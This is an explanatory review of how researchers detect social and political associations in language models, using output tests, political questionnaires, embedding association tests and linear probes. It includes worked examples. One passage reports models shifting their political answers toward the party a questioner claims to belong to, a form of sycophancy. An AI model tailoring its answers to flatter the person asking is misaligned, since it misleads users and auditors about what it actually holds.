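# Finding Social and Political Associations Inside Language Models: Embedding Tests, Probes and Learned Features

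## What is a hidden association, and what do output tests miss?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It also picks up associations, which are links between a group or party and some other idea, such as a trait, a job or a risk. For example, it may link women with nursing, or a party with its favorite causes. An association is hidden when questioning the model does not reveal it. Researchers look for associations using output tests, which examine only what a model says or decides, and other methods, which examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

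A model can make similar decisions about two groups while representing them differently inside. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave an open model from Google 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second, a gap that chance easily explains. Inside the model, though, the average difference between the groups grew through the successive stages of processing until just before the last.

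### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers (48 in the Google model), and each layer adjusts every list based on the tokens before it. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. Real activations have thousands of entries, but an example with two entries is enough to show how researchers compare them.

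Say that two applications, identical apart from the name, produce the activations a = (10, 1) and b = (10, −1) at some layer. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists. To get it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

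A value of 1 means that the lists point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite ways. By this measure the two applications are nearly the same, but the second number in each list separates them perfectly. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, here (0, 1), and how far an activation lies along it (+1 for a, −1 for b) can stand for how strongly an idea is present. Tripathy and Buckmann found the same combination, with cosine similarity within pairs staying close to 1 through almost the whole model while the difference grew. Multiplying both lists by 10 raises the distance between them from 2 to 20 without changing the angle, so researchers often divide the distance by the length of the activations.

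Suppose the rest of the model approves an application whenever the first number exceeds 8. Both applicants pass, and the name makes no difference. If the activations stay the same but the rule requires the two numbers to add up to more than 10, a passes with 11 and b fails with 9.

### Encoded, stated and used

A model encodes a piece of information if someone can recover it from the activations. It uses the information in a decision if changing or removing the information would change the decision. The model's answers to questions about the information are a third matter, and evidence about any one of the three is weak evidence about the others.

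Training is one reason a model's outputs can differ from its internal associations. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and the result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people talk to. This further training mainly rewards and penalizes outputs, so it can teach a model not to express a stereotype without removing whatever inside the model corresponds to it.

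Encoding a group is also different from encoding an association. A model may separate names by the race they suggest, and that information may be useful for harmless tasks. It would be worrying if the model linked that information to something else, such as the risk of defaulting on a loan.

### Matched pairs and stereotype questions

A matched-pair test compares a model's outputs on two inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. If the pair is well made, only that sign can explain a difference in the outputs, so the test is directly relevant to how the model behaves in use.

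Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran a large test of this kind with neighborhoods in place of names. They took real American mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, replacing only the area's relative income and minority share with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region. The two areas' relative incomes had to match within 10%, so a small difference in income remained alongside the racial one. Four small open models judged the 8,373 pairs.

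Three of the four models refused the minority-area version more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap, refusing 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications with a White area substituted. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost equal rates and would have passed most audits. But the models also had to choose reasons for each refusal from the nine codes that American lenders use, and Mistral's choices differed between the versions. When it refused both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic area, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-area version and 2.56 for the White-area version. It chose "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to fix or dispute, in 51.3% of these Hispanic-area refusals and 7.7% of the White-area ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be somewhat inflated,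 because the prompts contained no credit scores and the models may have relied more on the neighborhood as a result.

Stereotype question sets refer to groups more openly. In the ambiguous part of BBQ, a widely used set, each question describes people from different groups but leaves out the fact needed to answer it. The options are a stereotyped answer, its opposite and "not enough info", which is correct. GPT-4 chose the correct option on 98% of these questions, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*.

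That result may depend partly on the form of the question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) rewrote BBQ and several other datasets in two forms. One form asks about a single person (should the school hire Mary to teach math?), and the other makes the model choose between Mary and James. Their score is the difference between the preferences for the two sides, so 0 means parity and 1 means a complete preference for one side. On BBQ's gender questions, one Qwen model scored 0.34 when it had to compare people and only about 0.02 when it judged them one at a time. When the models had to say whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, nine out of ten scored 0.85 or more toward the man. When the text supplied the facts needed to answer, scores on the two forms no longer differed significantly.

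### Word-association prompts

Bai and colleagues wanted a less direct test that would also work on models whose internals they could not reach. They borrowed from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. The prompt gives a model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as Julia and Ben, and tells it to write one label after each word. With seven wedding words and seven office words, the score is

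(share of wedding words given to Julia) + (share of office words given to Ben) − 1

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 ≈ 0.29. (The general formula in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 0.35 for the same answers. The two versions agree when both names receive equally many words.)

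GPT-4 was nearly faultless on BBQ, but in one example it paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white". Across eight models, the test found significant stereotyped pairings on 19 of 21 topics. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly reports that seven models showed no bias when questioned directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender".

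Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, treat outputs of this sort as a proxy for a model's internal representations. That seems too generous, because a score can depend on how a model is run as well as on the model itself. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 15 topics with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 when they switched reasoning on. OpenAI's fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but that comparison was between two different models. Gemini's and Llama's scores hardly changed.

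The choice of test words can also distort a score. "Dark" and "light" carry bad and good meanings unrelated to people, and Apsel and Jones suggest this is why reasoning barely changed the skin-tone score. Part of such a score may be an artifact, an apparent association that the method or word list produces. The artifact probably doesn't explain the whole score, because Bai and colleagues found weaker but still measurable links when they replaced the color words with African and Arab names.

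### Political questionnaires and the forced choice

The standard instrument for party politics is a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Many studies have placed instruction-tuned models on the libertarian left.

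Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how the test's format affects models' answers. Of the 12 earlier studies they found, 10 had instructed the model to pick one of the four answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested gave no valid answer to any proposition, and even the model with the most valid answers gave invalid ones to about a quarter of the propositions. In most of a sample of the invalid answers, the models stressed that an AI has no personal opinions, and in many they gave arguments for both sides.

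They then removed the answer options for two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and asked for free text, such as a blog post, that still took a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed in the other direction. This pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice items than a change of politics. The questionnaire still scores agreement as a political position, so most of the changes on economic items counted as moves to the right.

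The prompt's wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5's score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt asked for its opinion on the propositions instead of how it perceived them. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart, although the score stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same sensitivity. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Most models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but the result shifted with the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model was asked for free-text reasoning before choosing. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash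 and colleagues (2025) found that further training also shifts scores, and that political text shifts them no differently from politically neutral text.

Debevc and colleagues also point out that a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option, will look moderate, because its score averaged over option orders is (0, 0), the center of the chart. This may explain why base models, which often answer questions incoherently, looked centrist on three questionnaires in Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) but leaned mildly left in the text they wrote.

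*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the forced choice may create the left lean, because a model that would normally lay out both sides has to pick one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers some support from outside politics. When its 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. But Rozado found mostly left-leaning content in policy recommendations that conversational models wrote with no options to choose from. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that a neutral option reduces the number of definite answers about social groups but leaves the remaining ones skewed. Researchers disagree about how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which cultural alignment effects grew stronger without the closed choice, and another in which results stayed fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended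 questions.

A forced choice is best read as a measure of what a model does when it cannot abstain. It is therefore relevant to a system that has to rank two job candidates, but it provides little evidence about how a chatbot explains tax policy, because the chatbot doesn't have to pick a side.

Asking for free-text answers does not remove the problem, since the question still carries signals about the person asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", without changing the underlying question. The swap reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones, and framing effects appeared in both free text and multiple choice. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026)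 changed only who was asking. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, six models gave answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed, in one added sentence, to be a conservative Republican, and rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

### Comparison with legislators and voters

Some researchers compare models with what politicians say and do. Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each American party's speeches in Congress and counted them in text that models wrote. Every conversational model used language closer to the Democrats'. The same count, applied to 48 news outlets, correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of their bias, which is good evidence that it measures something political. Rozado concedes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply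 be more common in everyday English. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and found mostly center-left positions. The basic prompt again forced a choice, allowing only "for" or "against".

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tests whether a model's answers to a political questionnaire predict how it votes. Sixty-six models filled in a Swiss election questionnaire. Nine leading models, eight of which were included in the analysis, also voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries. On the questionnaire, the models' agreement with the parties fell from left to right (an average rank correlation of −0.77). On the referendums, agreement peaked at the center. A model's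 position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest link. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones about equally, which suggests a bias toward the status quo more than an ideology. The prompts gave each referendum's title and date, so some models may have relied on memorized outcomes; GPT-5.4 matched the popular result 97.9% of the time.

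### What output tests measure and what they leave out

Unlike internal methods, output tests measure a model's behavior directly. If a model rejects an applicant because of their neighborhood, the applicant is worse off regardless of the model's activations, and a difference in activations harms nobody unless it affects an output. Output tests also work on closed models.

Output tests cover only the questions someone thought to ask. *MortarBench* (2026) includes a step that approve-or-deny audits skip, in which a model reads a list of bank deposits and picks out any that could be of foreign origin. Non-English names led models to label deposits foreign in 74.0% of cases. A clean result also does not carry over to untested situations, as the effect of one sentence about the asker's party shows. Röttger and colleagues state more generally that no finite set of observed outputs can guarantee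 how a model will behave.

The cause of a result is even harder to find. In the mortgage test, three of the models cited poor collateral more often for minority areas, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. The models may link such areas with falling house prices or unreliable borrowers, or the small remaining difference in area income may have contributed. Further output tests could narrow this down by varying one field at a time, but they would not show what the models compute between the application and the refusal. Agarwal and colleagues propose training classifiers on the models' internal representations to find that out.

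## What do embedding association tests measure, and when do they mislead?

The simplest way to look for associations inside a model is to measure how close together its words lie. Embedding association tests do this with word lists from psychology. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the first, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They applied it to GloVe, a program that reads a large body of text and gives each word a single fixed vector, called a word embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

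The WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, the timed pairing task that also inspired Bai and colleagues' prompts. In that task, most people pair flower names with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones. Caliskan and colleagues kept the psychologists' word lists but measured cosine similarity between word embeddings instead of reaction time. The analogy is loose because reaction times can reveal attitudes that people don't express, whereas text also contains attitudes that its writers stated openly. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that a WEAT score therefore mixes explicit and implicit bias.

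### How the test works

The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, which usually stand for groups, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

A positive score means that w is closer on average to the words in A than to those in B. The table below gives invented cosine similarities for two male names (X), two female names (Y), two career words (A) and two family words (B).

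| | office | salary | home | wedding | s(w, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Paul | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Lisa | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Amy | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

The effect size compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

The group means are 0.08 and −0.08, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0894, so d = 0.16/0.0894 ≈ 1.79. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect.

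A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a gap this large. It takes the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y, which is 0.32 here, and recalculates it for every way of dividing the target words into two equal sets. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger number. Four names allow only six divisions. None gives a number larger than 0.32, but being the largest of only six values is weak evidence. The original career and family test used eight names on each side, which allows 12,870 divisions.

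Caliskan and colleagues found a range of associations in GloVe that psychologists had already found in people. Other researchers later reran three of the tests on GloVe. The effect size, d, was 1.50 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, 1.41 for White and Black Americans' names with the same words, and 1.81 for male and female names with career and family.

A large d does not necessarily mean a large gap between the groups, because d measures the gap relative to the spread of the scores. If every score in the table were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.79. When the sets are the same size, d also cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when all the words within each set have the same score.

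### The same word in different sentences

GloVe has one vector for "Katie", but a language model computes a new activation for the name at every layer each time it appears. To run a WEAT on a language model, researchers have to choose which sentences, layer and position to take the vectors from.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts each word into short templates such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". The templates are meant to add almost no meaning, so that the result depends mainly on the inserted word. The paper's Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the WEAT formulas to one vector per sentence. Depending on the model, this vector is a combination of all the token vectors, the activation at the last token, or the activation at a special marker that opens the sentence.

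BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 0.62 on flowers and insects but only 0.05 on White and Black names and 0.08 on gender and careers. May and colleagues warn that the low scores don't show BERT is unbiased, because the test can detect bias but can't rule it out. Their results were also inconsistent. A model that links men with math and women with art should do much the same for science and art. In BERT the p-value was 0.00001 for math and 0.14 for science, while in OpenAI's first GPT model it was 0.89 for math and 0.0001 for science. They concluded that the sentences in a set did not form one coherent concept for these models.

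Some of the strange results came from a coding error. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the tests and found that the original code for ELMo, another early model, had retrieved vectors for characters instead of tokens. When they fixed the error, ELMo's score for gender and careers rose from −0.38 to 1.38.

A vector for a whole sentence can also weaken the signal from the word being tested. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), Tan and Celis kept the templates but used the vector of the inserted word. This seems to be the better choice, because Husse and Spitz found that sentence vectors gave smaller scores and fewer significant ones across all the tests they tried.

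Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped the templates. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes real sentences from Reddit comments, so each test word has many vectors. Even 20 words with two sentences each allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. CEAT therefore picks one vector per word at random, calculates d, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then combines the results in a weighted average:

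combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within draw i and σ² is the variance between draws, so noisier draws count for less.

The combined effect for gender and careers was 1.27 for ELMo, 0.92 for BERT, 0.19 for GPT and 0.36 for GPT-2. But BERT's score fell to 0.41 when Guo and Caliskan replaced freely sampled sentences with one fixed set for all four models. The names and attribute words were the same in both runs.

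CEAT's p-values need particular care because they depend on the number of draws as well as the size of the effect. One racial test on BERT gave a negligible combined effect of 0.02 with a p-value below 0.0000001. Five tests that were significant with 10,000 draws were not significant with 1,000, although no combined effect changed by more than 0.1. More draws make the average more precise, but they add no new names or attribute words, so they can't show whether a different word list would give the same result.

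The three versions largely agree on which associations are strongest in ELMo, but not in BERT. When Husse and Spitz compared them on eight topics, the scores for ELMo correlated at 0.79 to 0.86. For BERT, the correlation was 0.02 between SEAT and CEAT, and −0.44 between sentence vectors and word vectors in the same templates. These figures are rough because they rest on only eight topics, but a ranking of BERT's biases clearly depends a lot on the test.

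### Word lists that change the answer

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how far the choice of words can go. They used the smallest possible test, with one target word in each set. Call the two association scores s₁ and s₂. Their mean is (s₁ + s₂)/2, and each score lies |s₁ − s₂|/2 away from it, so the standard deviation is also |s₁ − s₂|/2. The effect size is then

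d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂|/2) = 2 or −2

whatever the words are, unless the two scores are exactly equal. (Some software divides by n − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation, and the constant becomes 1.41.) With one word on each side, d gives the direction of a difference and nothing about its size.

Ethayarajh and colleagues then showed that they could get the result they wanted by choosing the attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Both times the effect size d was at its maximum and p was 0. With "girlish" and "boyish", p rose to 0.5, so the association was no longer significant.

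These examples are less damaging to real tests than they look. With two target words there are only two possible divisions, so p can only be 0 or 0.5. In the "girlish" case, "door" was closer to "boyish" than "curtain" was, which agrees with the "masculine" result. The p-value was 0.5 only because the test was one-sided and checked for the opposite association. The reversal of the result for "dog" and "cat" rested entirely on a difference of 0.001.

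Longer lists are more stable but still have problems. Husse and Spitz repeated a CEAT comparison of Black women's and White men's names in GPT-2 and got 0.48, compared with Guo and Caliskan's −0.19. They attribute the change to compound attribute words that the earlier study had shortened, such as "fried-chicken" to "chicken". *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much larger lists of emotional words and confirmed that White Americans' names lay closer to positive words than Black Americans' names did. It found no clear difference between men's and women's names.

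Translating a test into another language can also distort its scores. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined a Spanish WEAT translated literally from English. It kept names like "Amy", which sound upper-class in Spanish. The nouns for science and for art were also nearly all grammatically feminine, and nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, so the scores partly measured grammar. The researchers wrote new word lists instead.

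A word list also limits the test to associations its designer thought of. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never thinks to test Indian surnames for caste bias. In the paper's approach, an algorithm generates the tests from the embedding, and crowd workers check whether the results match human stereotypes.

### Word frequency and vector length

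Even a good word list can give a false result if some of its words are more common than others. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w neutral between x and y if x and y are interchangeable around w in the training text. In an idealized GloVe embedding, a neutral word has the same inner product (the entries multiplied pair by pair and added up) with both. Cosine similarity divides each inner product by the lengths of the vectors, which depend on word frequency in these embeddings, so w can score as closer to one of the two words when their frequencies differ.

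Suppose w has length 5 and an inner product of 6 with both x and y, but x has length 2 and y has length 3. The cosine of w with x is 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6, and its cosine with y is 6/(5 × 3) = 0.4. The neutral word w gets an association score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 toward x only because x has the shorter vector.

Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts, so many gender tests largely avoid this problem. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words have no such natural pairing and are more affected. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and later work such as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) repeats the claim. The proof seems to support only the narrower claim that a score can differ from zero when the word is neutral. The same distortion could also hide a real association if the lengths shifted the score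 in the opposite direction.

Their replacement measures a word's vector w along a single direction b. To find b, they subtract the vectors in pairs such as "woman" and "man" and take the main direction that the differences share. The score is the inner product of w and b, without dividing by the length of w. Because this score can be interpreted directly in terms of word counts, they could compare an embedding with its training text. On average, randomly chosen words were no more gendered in the embedding than in the text, but stereotyped words were. For example, "nurse" scored −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the embedding, where negative means female.

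### A few outsized dimensions

Many transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, have a related problem. A few entries of each activation are so much larger than the rest that they dominate every cosine, even though they have little to do with what the word means.

Suppose each vector has a very large first entry, and only the second entry carries meaning. Let the attribute vectors be a = (20, 1) and b = (20, −1), and the target vectors x = (30, 1) and y = (10, 1). The two targets have the same second entry. All four cosines are above 0.98, but the association scores are about 0.003 for x and 0.010 for y, because the first entry makes x longer than y. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into an effect size of −2.

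May and colleagues suggested that cosine similarity might not suit sentence encoders. A common remedy is to rescale the entries of the embeddings so that they all have the same average and spread over a large sample of words before calculating cosines. A score from a modern model is hard to interpret unless the researchers report whether they did this.

### Neighbors that survive debiasing

The problems so far concern how to measure closeness to a chosen set of words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, questioned whether closeness to explicitly gendered words is the right thing to measure. A popular method for removing bias from embeddings finds a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and sets every gender-neutral word's position along it to zero. After that, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

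With the gender direction removed, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". An invented example with three-entry vectors shows why. Let the first entry be gender, and let nurse = (−1, 3, 1), receptionist = (−1, 3, 0) and captain = (1, −1, 3). Setting the first entry to zero changes the cosine between nurse and receptionist from 0.953 to 0.949. The cosine between nurse and captain changes from −0.09 to 0. The words are grouped almost exactly as before because their other two entries haven't changed.

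Gonen and Goldberg tested this on real embeddings. They took the 500 most male and the 500 most female words, judged by their positions before debiasing, and left out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then had an algorithm sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. With a second debiasing method, which changed how the embedding was trained, the accuracy was 85.6%.

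They also proposed a new measure of bias, the share of a word's nearest neighbors that are stereotypically male or female. After debiasing, this measure still correlated with the original bias at 0.686, only slightly below the 0.741 before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the debiased words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy. The WEAT result for names with career and family words also remained highly significant.

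These results may partly reflect topic rather than gender. The most female words included "bra", "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "teammates", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery". An algorithm that only separated clothing and bodies from sports would score well on these words. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that removing a direction guarantees neutrality only with respect to the word pairs that define it, which may explain why the clusters remain.

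Either way, as Gonen and Goldberg point out, a résumé-screening program that has learned from past decisions to prefer men doesn't need the word "he". It can learn from a few stereotypically male words and generalize to their neighbors in the embedding space. They write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. This is the early argument for examining a word's whole neighborhood, and researchers now apply the same idea to the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

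### The case for the tests and their current use

These tests require little computation and are unusually transparent. They need only a list of words and a set of vectors, with no labeled data or training, and anyone can check the calculation by hand. A critic can rerun a test with different words in minutes, which is partly why the flaws described above are so well documented.

The scores also track real patterns in text and society, which would be unlikely if they were only an artifact of vector length. Caliskan and colleagues used a variant of the test to measure the gender associations of occupation words, and these correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Bansal, 2022) describes two further studies. In one, researchers trained embeddings on a century of American text and found that the measured stereotypes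 moved with social changes such as the women's movement. In the other, researchers identified the training documents with the most influence on a WEAT score, and removing ten of them reduced the effect size by 40%.

That evidence concerns what an embedding has learned from its training text. We can infer little from it about how a system built on the embedding will behave, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in the systems that use them.

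Recent projects have mostly adapted the tests to new languages and groups. *IndiBias* (2024) uses SEAT to study Indian identities, with templates such as "Anjali is here". *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) applies the WEAT to European languages, and cautions that an effect size may be an artifact of how the vectors are distributed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used parts of the tests on their own. Apsel and Jones use prompts for the word-pairing task instead of comparing vectors, while Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study measures cosines without the tests' word lists.

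Any full association test that is still run should include flowers and insects as a control. Husse and Spitz's CEAT score for gender and careers in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was 0.00. But BLOOM scored only 0.08 on flowers and insects, so the test barely detected even an association that almost everyone shares, and the 0.00 is weak evidence that BLOOM doesn't link gender with careers.

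## What does a probe for race, gender or party show?

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label, such as the party of the person who wrote the text. It learns from labeled texts how much weight to give each entry of the activation. An embedding association test counts every entry of a vector, so a few large entries unrelated to the question can dominate the result. A probe's success depends on the labeled texts as well as on the model.

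### How to build a probe

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes in the usual way on four open models. They wrote 2,500 short messages in which users state their gender, race and class, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They included the neighbor so that the probe would learn to detect the user's traits rather than any mention of "rich". They ran the messages through each model, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and trained a separate logistic regression for each attribute and layer.

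Logistic regression turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation, and w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results. Training adjusts w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for texts with the label and close to 0 for the others. Because w has as many entries as the activation, it is also a direction, and w·h measures how far an activation lies along it.

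A probe with more weights than training texts can almost always fit the texts' labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so researchers test it on texts it did not train on. They report either accuracy or the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a random text with the label a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's best probes had AUCs of 0.990 to 0.999 in the three larger models and 0.921 in the smallest, OLMo2-1B.

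A simpler way to get a direction is to use the difference between group means, which is the average activation of one group's texts minus the other's. This direction can differ from the probe's, as in this example with four invented texts. Each activation's first entry is the text's formality, and its second is that formality plus 1 for a Democrat or minus 1 for a Republican.

| Text | Activation | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (−1, 1) |
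|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, informal | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Democrat, formal | (4, 5) | 5 | 1 |
| Republican, informal | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Republican, formal | (4, 3) | 3 | −1 |

The group means are (2, 3) and (2, 1), so their difference points along (0, 1). The formal Republican text scores higher in that direction than the informal Democratic one, which is the wrong order. The other three Democrat–Republican pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 3/4 = 0.75. Logistic regression can give the direction (−1, 1), which subtracts formality and has an AUC of 1. The first entry then gets a large weight, although it carries no information about party on its own.

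### Gender, race and class

Detecting gender after a user has written "I'm a woman" is unsurprising, so a probe's results are more informative on messages that don't mention the attribute. When users gave only a name, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes for Magistral, a French model, had an AUC of 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race (Black or White) from last names.

They also applied the probes to messages that mentioned only an occupation. Across 50 occupations, the gender readings correlated with the real share of women at 0.785 to 0.866, depending on the model. The class readings correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.396 to 0.701. In OLMo, whose training text is public, the gender readings also correlated at 0.795 with the gender of the people described in each job in that text. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) also found that models infer users' demographics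 from stereotypical cues.

The occupation test measures an association between jobs and gender, not just whether the model encodes gender, because the user mentions a job and the probe detects a gender. A model's associations can change without affecting its ability to recognize groups. For example, Shan and Mueller (2026) reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions in Gemma-2-9B without making the model worse at recognizing groups from names.

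Researchers can also measure the trait instead of the group. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) estimates the user's apparent expertise from a model's activations and examines whether the estimate changes with the user's race, gender or social status. It concludes that output tests understate the associations inside the models. Stating a relevant occupation usually raised the estimate and narrowed the differences between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it often did the opposite in Gemma-2-9B.

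### Political perspective

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) labeled politicians' ideology on a continuous scale. They used DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes and which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They asked three small chat models to write a statement as each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens.

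Each model has 1,024 heads, and each head got its own probe. Because the label is a number, the probes used ridge regression, which chooses weights θ to minimize

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where x is the head's activation, y is the lawmaker's score, and the second term penalizes large weights. Kim and colleagues trained on half the lawmakers and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The best head in each model produced a rank correlation of 0.846 to 0.861 with the true scores. More flexible, nonlinear probes did about equally well.

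Much of that correlation could come from party membership. If Congress were evenly split and every Democrat voted to the left of every Republican, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach a correlation of 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in rank lies between the parties. An overall correlation of 0.85 would then require a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probes probably do detect differences of degree, but less precisely than one might assume from the overall correlation.

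The prompts contained little besides a name, so the models might have memorized published scores. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The probes' readings correlated at 0.720 to 0.798 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. Outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so this is good evidence that the probes found something more general than memorized scores.

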